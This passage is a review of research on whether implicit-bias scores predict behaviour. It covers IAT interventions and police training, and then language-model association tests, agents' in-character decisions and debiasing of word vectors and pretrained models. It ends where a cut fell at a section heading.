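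$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

Here *a* is the intervention's effect on the score, and *b* is the slope relating the score to behaviour among people who had the same treatment. If training lowers scores by 0.30 standard deviations and the slope is 0.10, the indirect effect is a 0.03 fall in biased behaviour. If biased behaviour fell by 0.10 in total, the other 0.07 did not come from the change in scores.

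Forscher and colleagues could run this analysis on 63 samples. They found no statistically significant indirect effect on behaviour for any type of procedure. The results also did not vary between studies in a way that might point to a subgroup where mediation occurred.

They offer several explanations besides the possibility that the associations don't influence behaviour. Implicit tests contain a lot of random error, which makes *b* look smaller than it is. Many of the behavioural measures recorded a single act and had unknown reliability. Some procedures, such as instructing people to fake their responses, change the score without changing the associations, so there is no reason to expect them to change behaviour.

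Forscher and colleagues describe a different result from an experiment on newly formed attitudes. Smith, Ratliff and Nosek told people about unfamiliar policy proposals and randomly attributed each one to Democrats or Republicans. Implicit attitudes accounted for the effect of the party label on people's stated opinions, both immediately and five days later. The experiment measured opinions rather than behaviour, but it suggests that mediation can be detected when attitudes are new and samples are large.

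### How many people would a proper test need?

The average correlation between the IAT and behaviour in the largest review of the subject is 0.10, so 0.10 is a reasonable guess for the slope. If the whole correlation is causal, an intervention that lowers scores by 0.30 standard deviations, about as much as the best procedures in the meta-analysis, should change behaviour by 0.03 standard deviations. For a decision that goes each way half the time, that is a change of 1.5 percentage points.

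To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many people in each:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. With δ at 0.03, a study needs about 17,400 people per group, or nearly 35,000 in all. The samples in the meta-analysis averaged about 150 people. A study with 100 people in each group would detect an effect of 0.03 between 5% and 6% of the time, barely above the 5% rate at which it would report a difference if there were none.

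A null result from a study of that size therefore can't distinguish a weak causal link from no link. Combining studies helps, but not enough to make that distinction. For procedures that weaken associations directly, the expected effect on behaviour through the score is 0.23 × 0.10, or about 0.02. That is only just inside the interval of 0.01 to 0.20 that Forscher and colleagues report, which is too wide to show whether an effect this small exists.

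The required sample size depends heavily on the slope. If half the variation in IAT scores is random error, an intervention that shifts the underlying associations should have twice the effect on behaviour, 0.06, and the number needed falls to about 4,400 people per group. That is still far more than psychologists usually recruit.

Mediation analysis needs fewer people because it estimates the two steps separately, and each is larger than their product. About 800 people are enough to detect a slope of 0.10. Finding no mediation across 63 samples is therefore better evidence against a causal link than finding only small changes in behaviour. But the experiments randomised only the intervention, so *b* is still a correlation between bias scores and behaviour, and treating it as causal assumes part of what the analysis is meant to test.

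### Longer programmes

Five minutes may be too short. Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, treated bias as a habit that people can break with motivation, awareness and practice. Their programme explained how implicit bias can lead to discrimination and taught everyday strategies, such as noticing and replacing stereotyped thoughts or seeking more contact with members of other groups. Participants' implicit bias was lower for up to eight weeks, and they became more concerned about discrimination. This was the most encouraging result in the field, but the study had fewer than a hundred participants.

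In *Breaking the prejudice habit*, Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 292 people and measured the outcomes every other day for two weeks. The programme again raised concern about discrimination, but it did not lower implicit bias relative to the control group, because scores fell in both. When the researchers contacted some participants again two years later, those who had taken the programme were more likely to object on a public online forum to an essay endorsing racial stereotyping.

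The programme changed behaviour fairly durably, even though it had no detectable effect of its own on the IAT. University departments that received workshops based on the same approach also reportedly hired women as faculty more equitably. The programme may well work by changing what people know and care about, in which case the IAT would be a poor way to judge it.

### Police training

The largest field test took place in New York, where the police department began training its 36,000 officers about implicit bias in 2018, according to the John F. Finn Institute's *Impacts of implicit bias awareness training in the NYPD*. Worden, Najdowski and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias Training for Police*, analysed a randomised trial with 14,471 of the officers. Groups of police commands received the one-day course at different times, in random order, and those still waiting served as a comparison.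 They used police records to estimate training's effect on racial and ethnic disparities in stops, arrests, summonses, frisks, searches and use of force. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant.

Robert Worden, who led the evaluation, told WCLK (2020) that officers understood implicit bias better after the course, but that his team could not detect any effect on enforcement. The broadcaster also reported that this null result doesn't disprove an effect. With 14,471 officers, the trial looks nearly large enough to detect a very small effect, but officers in the same command share supervisors, neighbourhoods and crime patterns, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. The trial also tested a course in recognising and managing bias, and its main outcomes were enforcement records, so it shows more about whether such courses work than about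 whether a lower IAT score would change policing.

Calvin Lai, who led the contest, later studied a day-long course on bias taken by 3,764 American police officers. The officers knew more about bias for at least a month afterwards, but the course did not durably increase their concern about it or their use of strategies against it. Lai concludes in *Commonly used police diversity training unlikely to change officers' behavior, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2023) that current training is unlikely to change what police do. The fading effects make this a reasonable inference, although the study did not observe officers at work.

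*Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias*, a review of policing research, finds that bias training has at best had no effect on racial disparities in the field, and recommends giving officers fewer occasions to use discretion. A smaller evaluation found modest benefits, which its researchers called tentative. In a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago officers, a different kind of training did affect performance in the field. It taught officers to consider different interpretations of a situation before acting, and addressed how they make decisions under pressure rather than their associations with racial groups.

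### Why do the scores rebound?

In the larger follow-up study, the correlation between a student's first score and the score a few days later was only 0.25. The group averages rose again, but individual students did not reliably return to their own starting points. This counts against the obvious explanation for the follow-up results, that implicit bias is a stable trait which an intervention can change only briefly.

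Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed in 2017 that IAT scores reflect situations more than people. They called this the "bias of crowds". *Cognitive Malleability and the Wisdom of Independent Aggregation* (2017) traces the idea to the wisdom of crowds, in which an average of many people's rough estimates can be accurate even when most of the individual estimates are not. On the bias of crowds view, what a person has recently seen or heard makes some associations come to mind more easily. These influences vary from hour to hour, but people in the same place share many of them, so the average for a city or a campus stays much the same. An intervention briefly adds a new influence, and then people go back to their usual surroundings. A language model with fixed weights has no obvious equivalent of this return.

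Vuletich and Payne (2019), in *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, tested the idea by reanalysing data on 4,842 students from the larger follow-up study. Individual scores fluctuated, but each campus's average returned to its earlier level, with a correlation of 0.72 between the averages before and after. Vuletich and Payne concluded that the environments were stable rather than the students' attitudes.

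Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that ordinary measurement error explains the same pattern. If each person has a stable level of bias and the IAT measures it imprecisely, individual scores will vary from one test to the next. Averaging over many people cancels most of the error, so group averages will look stable.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. The students came from 18 campuses, or about 270 per campus. Suppose differences between campuses account for 1% of the variation in scores, and an individual's two scores correlate at 0.25. The campus averages would then correlate at about 0.80. So the averages can correlate highly even when campuses hardly differ, and the correlation doesn't show whether campuses differ because of their surroundings or because they attract different students.

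One way to choose between these accounts is to test the same people many times. If bias belongs to individuals, averaging each person's scores should produce a stable result. In *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias can be Measured Reliably*, Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai report that repeating the same IAT does give reliable individual scores. This favours Connor and Evers, although people whose surroundings stay the same would also get consistent scores. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) note that complaints about the IAT's instability partly assume that it ought to measure a stable trait, which is the point in dispute. Rivers, Rees and colleagues (2017) hold that, as their title puts it, *Implicit Bias Reflects the Personal and the Social*, and nothing in the follow-up data rules this out.

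If bias is a personal trait, a longer or better intervention might still change it. If it comes mostly from people's surroundings, they will pick it up again until those surroundings change. Forscher and colleagues raise a third possibility, that associations are a "scar" left by ideas that often occur together in a person's environment, and have little influence on behaviour. Scores could then still predict behaviour, because the same environment shapes both, but lowering them would do little to change behaviour. They acknowledge that this does not explain why implicit scores predict behaviour less well in people with more working memory. That pattern makes sense if associations do influence behaviour and more working memory helps people override them.

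## Do bias scores predict what language models do?

The most direct evidence that a bias score predicts a language model's choices comes from a test modeled on the IAT. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that GPT-4 looked almost free of bias on existing benchmarks. For example, when a BBQ passage did not give enough information to answer the question, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. They suspected that the benchmarks were not sensitive enough, so they wrote one test of GPT-4's associations and another of its decisions.

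### Julia, Ben and the two workshops

The association prompt gives the model a list of words in random order and tells it to write one of two names, say Julia or Ben, after each. Some of the words concern family, such as "wedding", and others concern work, such as "office". The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{family words given to Julia}}{\text{all words given to Julia}} + \frac{\text{work words given to Ben}}{\text{all words given to Ben}} - 1$$

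The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In a version about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects each to "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven for "girl" were arts or humanities and five of the seven for "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In a version about race, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

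The decision prompt asks the model to write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. It then asks who should lead which. An answer scores 1 if it follows the stereotype and 0 if it reverses it, so an average of 0.5 means no bias.

Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, using 33,600 prompts about 21 stereotypes of race, gender, religion and health. The models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but bias in decisions was not clearly related to model size.

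Within a single model, GPT-4, prompts with higher association scores were more likely to produce stereotyped decisions. An increase of 1 in the score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If GPT-4 made the stereotyped choice half the time at a score of 0, it would make it about 73% of the time at a score of 1. That is a much stronger link than psychologists usually find between the IAT and behaviour.

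The study's design may account for part of this link. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt so they could pair each association score with one decision, as a psychologist pairs two measurements of the same person. But if GPT-4 has just put "Ben" after "management", it can draw on that pairing when it decides who should lead the management workshop. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-4 a word list with the names swapped before it makes the decision. If the decisions followed that list, much of the link would come from copying.

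The workshop question also repeats the content of the association test, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it less realistic. It compares two people, and the only information about them is what GPT-4 has just made up. When the researchers instead asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, much of the bias disappeared. GPT-4 approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. Across all the stereotypes, it approved favourable roles about equally often for marginalised groups and others, but it approved unfavourable roles more often for marginalised groups (85%) than for others (59%). An employer who screens résumés one at a time is asking something closer to the yes-or-no question than to the workshop question, which is more like choosing between two finalists.

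Bai and colleagues also calculated WEAT-style association scores from OpenAI's embeddings. These predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than the word lists did, which is unsurprising because GPT-4's activations are not public and the embeddings came from separate OpenAI models. But the word lists also predicted decisions better in a smaller Llama model whose activations they could read. Scores computed from activations were therefore the weaker predictor in both cases, even though activations are what an internal intervention changes.

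### Strong associations with even-handed decisions

In Santiago, Chile, some surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used this pattern to test separately whether eight recent models associate surnames with status and whether surnames affect their decisions. The study compared ten elite Chilean surnames with ten common ones. It also included ten rare surnames with no particular status, because a model might react to a surname's rarity rather than its status.

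For the association score, the study gave the models only a surname and asked them to divide 100 points among universities of different prestige and another 100 among types of secondary school. The score is the average number of points given to the high-status options. For the decisions, the models scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. In this matched-pair test, each candidate appeared with an elite surname, a common surname and no name, while the evidence about them stayed the same. With some further variations, the study collected 8,256 responses.

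| Model | Association gap, elite minus common (points) | Decision gap, elite minus common (standard deviations) | Within the 0.10 margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
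| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | No |

The association gap was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. The decision gaps were close to zero, and five models passed an equivalence test with a preset margin of 0.10 standard deviations. The two GPT models failed the test because their estimates were too imprecise. Llama 4 Maverick's decision gap was just inside the margin, but its confidence interval extended beyond it.

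Across the eight models, association and decision correlated at 0.20. Abdullah X notes that eight models give an imprecise estimate, and the interval can be worked out by converting the correlation to a quantity whose errors roughly follow a bell curve:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

A correlation of 0.20 gives a z of about 0.20, and with eight models the standard error is 0.45. The 95% interval for z runs from about −0.67 to 1.08, which converts back to correlations from −0.59 to 0.79. The data are compatible with a strong positive relation, a fairly strong negative one, or none. If the true correlation were 0.10, as in the largest review of the IAT, detecting it reliably would take nearly 800 models, and there aren't 800 independent models to test.

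Another problem is that the decision gaps hardly vary between models, and a correlation needs both quantities to vary. Adding more models of this kind would not solve this. Measured in raw points, the eight gaps have a variance of 0.47, while their confidence intervals imply that sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 1.35. The study therefore detected no real differences between models in how they treated elite names, so there was nothing for an association score to predict. Even the sign of the correlation depends on the units, since it is 0.20 with raw points and −0.19 with the standardised gaps in the table.

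The results for individual models are more informative than the correlation. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association between elite surnames and high status, at 62 points, but its decision gap was −0.01 points (interval −0.35 to 0.32). The association therefore did not translate into favouring elite candidates in this task. A model can evidently have a strong association and make decisions that barely depend on it.

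However, this task may have made it easy to be fair. The candidates' files contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main version stated how much weight each deserved, which left little for a surname to influence. Abdullah X also tried a version without the weights and again found no elite advantage after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the files were still short and artificial, and the planned repeat runs were not done because spending had reached $7.10, over the preset limit of $6.75.

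Names did affect one model in a way that the status association scores did not predict. Qwen 3.7 Max rated candidates lower whenever a name was visible, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones.

### Short tests and bedtime stories

Lum and colleagues examined another downstream behaviour, longer writing, where stereotypes have more room to appear than in decisions about candidates. Their short test compared male and female next words, as in the "Sailor is" example, for 20 occupations in which most workers are men and 20 in which most are women.

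Models wrote three kinds of text for each of the same 40 occupations: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have that job, a user persona (a sketch of an imaginary customer that designers use when planning a product), and a simple paragraph for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts of each kind per occupation.

They dropped stories without gendered pronouns and counted each remaining story as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were masculine, and as female otherwise. If 27 of 30 stories about plumbers were male, the male share minus the female share would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If 24 of 30 stories about nurses were female, it would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

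Lum and colleagues summarised these differences in three ways, and did the same for the short test. Neutrality is their average size regardless of direction, here 0.7. Skew is their plain average, here 0.1, and shows whether a model leans towards men overall. Stereotype is their average when each difference counts as positive if it favours the gender that is more common in the job and negative if it doesn't, here also 0.7. The choice of score matters because a model that made every character male would get the worst possible score for neutrality and skew, but a perfect 0 for stereotype.

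The short test should have had a good chance of predicting the stories, since the occupations, the genders and the formulas were all the same. These are the rank correlations between them, across seven versions of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM:

| Kind of text | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

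The rank correlations average 0.12. With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and none comes close. With so few models, though, a moderate relation could easily have gone unnoticed.

Lum and colleagues therefore also tested whether the short test could be used to choose the least biased model. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, it picked the right one in three of nine comparisons, as many as expected from guessing. Among all seven models it was never right, while guessing would be expected to succeed once or twice. That result is still consistent with chance, because nine random guesses would all be wrong about a quarter of the time. The scoring rule may have contributed, because for skew and stereotype it treated the most negative score as the least biased, so a model that leaned heavily towards women would have ranked above a balanced one.

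Bias in one kind of writing did not predict bias in the other two either. The average correlations were 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. If bias in a model's stories is almost unrelated to bias in its personas, no general bias score can predict both well.

### Direct questions and agents' decisions

A low score on direct questions can also be misleading. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) compared models' answers to direct questions about social groups with how the models acted when playing members of those groups. For the direct questions, which were similar to BBQ's, they told a model what someone had done, such as evacuating before a possible flood, and asked it to choose the person's most likely gender from a list that included "unknown".

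In the other version, the model first invented 100 characters for each group, with names and backgrounds. It then played each character and chose whether to evacuate. The other scenarios were about joining a protest against official advice, sharing a negative article about a politician, and training as an astronaut or a plumber. The four scenarios were each tested with three groupings (gender, race and political ideology), which made 12 cases. The table shows how many of these had a statistically significant difference between groups.

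| Model | Direct questions | Decisions in character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 11 |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, the bias measured by direct questions nearly disappeared, while differences between the characters became much larger. In the protest scenario, 99 of GPT-4o's 100 Asian characters followed the official advice, and none of its Black or Native American characters did.

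It is less clear that these differences amount to discrimination, because the model was playing people rather than judging them, and groups do sometimes behave differently. Li and colleagues found six differences that several earlier studies of real people supported, such as women evacuating more often than men, and GPT-4o's characters differed in the same direction on all six. But the gaps were often extreme, and such stereotyping would matter to anyone who used these characters to plan for a real flood.

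The prompts also encouraged this result. When GPT-4o invented a character for the flood scenario, it had to say how likely that person was to evacuate, so a stereotype could enter the description before any decision. Without this request, the flood decisions no longer differed by gender or race. GPT-3 did well because most of its characters made the same choice regardless of their background or the details of the scenario. The reversal in the table may therefore partly reflect a growing ability to follow a character description. It is still evidence against using direct questions as a general check, because GPT-4o's nearly perfect answers did not predict what it would write when asked to portray people.

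### Do closely matched tests predict better?

Defenders of bias scores can reply that many of these comparisons are unfair because the test and the task concern different stereotypes. A test about women and science, for example, may not predict how a model treats secretaries. If this mismatch is the problem, the correlations should improve when the test and the task concern the same stereotype, and several studies have found that they do.

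*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared intrinsic and downstream measures of bias across 19 older models, such as BERT and GPT-2. One intrinsic measure, a version of WEAT adapted to language models, initially used pleasant and unpleasant words. Three of the downstream measures concerned toxic language, either in text the models wrote or in how they classified other people's posts. The nine correlations between the WEAT measure and these three, calculated separately for gender, race and religion, averaged 0.11.

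They then replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with non-toxic and toxic ones, and the average rose to 0.39. For gender and the toxicity of generated text, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Other attempts at matching had much less effect. StereoSet scores for race had a correlation of −0.18 with stereotypes in generated text. This rose to 0.08 when both covered the same racial groups, and to 0.02 when the generated text started from StereoSet's own sentences, but neither of these higher correlations is distinguishable from zero.

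*Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) reports a larger effect from the choice of test data. Orgad and Belinkov used versions of a model that predicts someone's occupation from a short biography, trained on data with different balances of men and women or with words such as "he" and "she" removed. Their intrinsic measure was how easily another program could recover a person's gender from the model's internal representations. It accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of unfairness in the predictions when it was computed on the biographies, but 2.5% when it was computed on a different set of sentences. The models and the predictions were the same in both comparisons.

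Katô and Miyao (2024) found the highest correlations, in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. They tested systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A biased system does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job. For each of two embedding methods, they produced 45 sets of word vectors with varying amounts of bias and trained a system on each set. When they calculated WEAT using the jobs in the test sentences, it correlated between 0.83 and 0.91 with the system's bias. With WEAT's usual lists about careers, maths and science, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.11.

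These figures show that a mismatched test can hide a real relation, including in earlier work such as that of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. But the two conditions differed in more than the word lists. Katô and Miyao varied the bias mostly by changing how strongly chosen words were linked to men or women. In the matched condition, they changed and measured job words, then tested a system on sentences about the same jobs. In the unmatched condition, they changed and measured words about careers, maths and science, and there is little reason to expect this to alter how a system interprets a sentence about a secretary. The correlation of about 0.9 therefore mainly shows that changing particular associations changes results on a task that depends directly on them. It is weaker evidence that scores would predict behaviour among unaltered models.

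Matching also failed on their other task, detecting hate speech. Even with words taken from the hate speech data, correlations with WEAT stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun task depends on a link between two words, which WEAT also measures, while a hateful word does not always make a post hateful. This explanation also fits Lum and colleagues' results. Their short test and their stories concerned the same jobs and genders, but a story depends on far more than the link between a job and the next word.

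A test seems to predict what a model does in a task best when the model has to use the association in much the same way in both, as with GPT-4's word lists and workshops. Covering the same group and topic isn't enough. There were hints of the same pattern in the IAT studies that Kurdi and colleagues reviewed.

This makes the score less useful to an employer. A benchmark is useful because it could save someone from testing every task separately, but it can't do that if it predicts results only on nearly identical tests. At some point it is simpler to run the task itself, which can be cheap. The accepted responses in Abdullah X's study, including thousands of scored candidates, cost $3.08.

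## Did debiasing early language systems make them fairer in use?

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers developed ways to remove bias from the language technology of the time, and gradually began to check whether the systems that used it became fairer. Those systems are now out of date, but they were small enough that a university team could train hundreds of them, repeatedly editing a system, retraining it and measuring the result.

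### Erasing gender from word vectors

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* set out the basic method in 2016. The researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They then found the single direction that best summarised the ten differences, and erased it from words that have no gender by definition, such as "nurse". If $\vec w$ is the word's vector and $\vec g$ is the gender direction, both of length 1, the new vector is

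$$\vec w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\vec w - (\vec w \cdot \vec g)\,\vec g}{\lVert \vec w - (\vec w \cdot \vec g)\,\vec g \rVert}$$

The top line subtracts the word vector's component along the gender direction, and the bottom line restores the vector's length to 1. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

To test the edit, the researchers generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and had ten American crowd workers judge each one. The share of analogies that most workers judged to show a gender stereotype fell from 19% before the edit to 6% after it. For the puzzle "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the edited vectors gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of vector quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

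Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that applications could use the edited vectors without amplifying gender bias, but they hadn't tested any applications. Their main example of harm was a hypothetical search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's when someone looks for a computer science student.

### The stereotypes that remained

Erasing the gender direction changes how close "nurse" is to "she", but hardly changes how close it is to "receptionist". Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a component of 0.3 towards women, and the cosine between them is 0.60. Gender contributes 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, of that. Erasing it leaves 0.51, and rescaling both vectors to length 1 raises the cosine to 0.56. Most words would change even less, since the average occupation in the 2016 study had a component of only 0.08 towards women or men.

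Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of the old pattern survived debiasing. They tested the 2016 vectors and a second set, trained from scratch to concentrate gender in one number that users could then drop. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards men before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most towards women, and had a program sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. For the 2016 vectors, the clusters matched the words' original leanings 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards, where chance would give about 50%. For the second set, the figure fell from 100% to 85.6%.

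They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words to predict which gender 4,000 other words had leaned toward before debiasing. After debiasing, its accuracy fell from 98.25% to 88.88% on the 2016 vectors and from 98.65% to 96.53% on the second set. Even on WEAT, gender was still significantly associated with family, career, arts, maths and science when first names such as Amy and John represented it.

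Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to favour men by favouring words that men tend to use, even if it is never told an applicant's gender. Their results show that embeddings contain the information a classifier would need to do this, but do not show that any real classifier uses it. The results may also overstate how much of that information concerns gender. The most "male" words included "training camp" and "knee surgery", which would probably cluster together in any embedding because both appear in sports news.

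### Pushing bias up and down

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested the assumption behind this work directly, by changing the bias in word vectors and measuring the effect on systems that used them. They chose two methods that move words around more thoroughly than erasing a gender direction, which leaves a word's neighbours in place. The first removed up to 5% of the sentences from the text used to compute the vectors, either ones that fitted a stereotype ("She was a talented housekeeper") or ones that went against it. The second took finished vectors and moved chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. Both methods could make the vectors more biased or less.

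For each set of vectors, the researchers calculated WEAT and trained a new system, either to identify whom a pronoun referred to in English or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They measured unfairness as a gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of true cases it finds). For example, a hate speech detector with lower recall for posts about women misses a larger share of the abuse aimed at them.

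The correlations between WEAT and these gaps ranged from moderately negative to moderately positive, and in most conditions there was no correlation. The clearest positive relation was in the pronoun task, for vectors from word2vec. It disappeared with another common algorithm, fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so that editing "child" also affects "childish". English hate speech detection showed no overall relation. For recall, a moderate positive relation when the researchers edited finished vectors cancelled out a moderate negative one when they edited the text. For Spanish, they had to write new WEAT word lists, partly because most of the science and art words in the existing translation were grammatically feminine. Gender bias in the Spanish systems showed no positive correlation with WEAT under any condition, and bias against migrants showed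 a positive correlation that the researchers attribute to noise.

Even before any edit, the choice of algorithm could reverse the direction of the bias. With fastText, precision in English was 10 points higher for hate speech about men than for hate speech about women. With word2vec, trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower for hate speech about men.

The positive result for pronouns fits what Katô and Miyao later found, since WEAT and the pronoun test both use words about careers. Editing vectors could therefore change what a system did, but WEAT did not reliably predict when this would happen, or even the direction of the change. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test the application itself.

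### Better scores from a damaged model

By the early 2020s, many developers had replaced fixed word vectors with pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa. These models learn from a large body of text by filling in missing words. A developer then adds a small classification layer and fine-tunes the whole model on labelled examples of one task.

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five ways of debiasing such models. Two of them built on the 2016 method. SentenceDebias erases a gender direction from the representation of a whole sentence. Iterative Nullspace Projection trains a classifier to detect gender, erases whatever the classifier used, and repeats the process.

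Benchmarks sometimes gave conflicting results for the same edit. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, preferred the stereotyped answer in 62.7% of StereoSet's gender items, where 50% means no preference. SentenceDebias lowered this to 56.1%, the largest improvement of any method tested on that model. But the same edit raised the average effect size on the sentence version of WEAT from 0.11 to 0.25. That test had shown no significant gender bias in GPT-2 before the edit, which Meade and colleagues took as a reason to doubt the test.

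They also found that lower bias scores often came with a loss of language ability, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model picks the stereotyped answer 60% of the time, and an edit damages it so that it guesses at random on half the items. Its score falls to 55%, halfway between 60% and the unbiased score of 50%. The model appears to have lost half its bias, but it is as biased as before on the items it still understands. StereoSet includes a partial check for this, by measuring how often the model prefers a sensible answer to a meaningless one such as "our housekeeper is computer".

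Debiasing had little effect on how well the models performed language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning, possibly because fine-tuning repaired some of the damage debiasing had done. If so, fine-tuning might also bring back some of the bias.

### Learning the bias again

*Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) tested seven pretrained models and three debiased versions of each. All three debiasing methods lowered bias on the benchmarks. In the tasks tested, bias generally fell when the models rated how similar two sentences were, but it rose when they predicted people's occupations from biographies or judged whether one sentence followed from another. For one version of BERT, one method improved every benchmark score but increased bias on every task.

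The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare three benchmark scores with bias on the three tasks. Tau is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The nine values ranged from −0.20 to 0.53 before fine-tuning, with an average of 0.11, and from −0.17 to 0.38 after it, with an average of 0.14. On average, then, a benchmark and a task agreed on which of two models was more biased about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

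Kaneko and colleagues then measured bias in two of the models every 500 steps of fine-tuning, and it increased in both the original and debiased versions. Some increase is expected, because a model that hasn't yet learned a task gets answers wrong at similar rates for everyone. But the debiased versions sometimes showed more bias than the originals, even early on. The researchers attribute the bias to the training examples, which contained many more masculine words than feminine ones, and to their labels. For instance, labeling "a woman is walking" as following from "a nurse is walking" teaches a model that nurses are women.

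Debiasing held up best on the sentence similarity task, whose training text was the least skewed towards men. That task also had only 5,700 training examples, against 251,000 and 393,000 for the others, so the models had less opportunity to relearn bias. Three tasks are too few to separate the two explanations.

### How much came from the pretrained model?

If fine-tuning supplies most of the bias, editing the pretrained model beforehand should make little difference. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), using two tasks, predicting occupations from online biographies and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia. In the biography task, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified a surgeon, for example, when the biography used "she" and when it used "he".

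RoBERTa's gender associations predicted where its classifier would be unfair. Across 28 occupations, the strength of the pretrained model's link between an occupation and "he" or "she" correlated at 0.43 with the gap in the classifier's accuracy between men and women. But reducing those associations with SentenceDebias left the gaps almost unchanged. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even when the researchers applied SentenceDebias at 50 times its normal strength, the gaps across occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the unedited model.

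They also trained the classifier from random starting weights, without pretraining. Its gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained version, so the biographies alone were enough to teach the classifier nearly the same pattern. The score had predicted behaviour but caused little of it, probably because the pretraining text and the biographies reflect the same inequalities. An analysis of all the versions together supported this. A 10% higher share of women's biographies in an occupation went with 6.5% higher accuracy for women relative to men. A large change in RoBERTa's associations went with a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction to the one expected.

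Simple fixes to the fine-tuning data also failed, even though the previous result suggested that this data was the problem. Balancing men's and women's biographies within each occupation barely changed the gaps. In the toxicity task, deleting every comment that mentioned a group such as gay people helped only when the model had no pretraining. The pretrained model had already learned how people use "gay" online, and classified the word on its own as toxic. Pretraining could therefore supply a bias that was absent from the task data, although erasing a direction before fine-tuning did not effectively remove bias from either task.

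### When mitigation carries over

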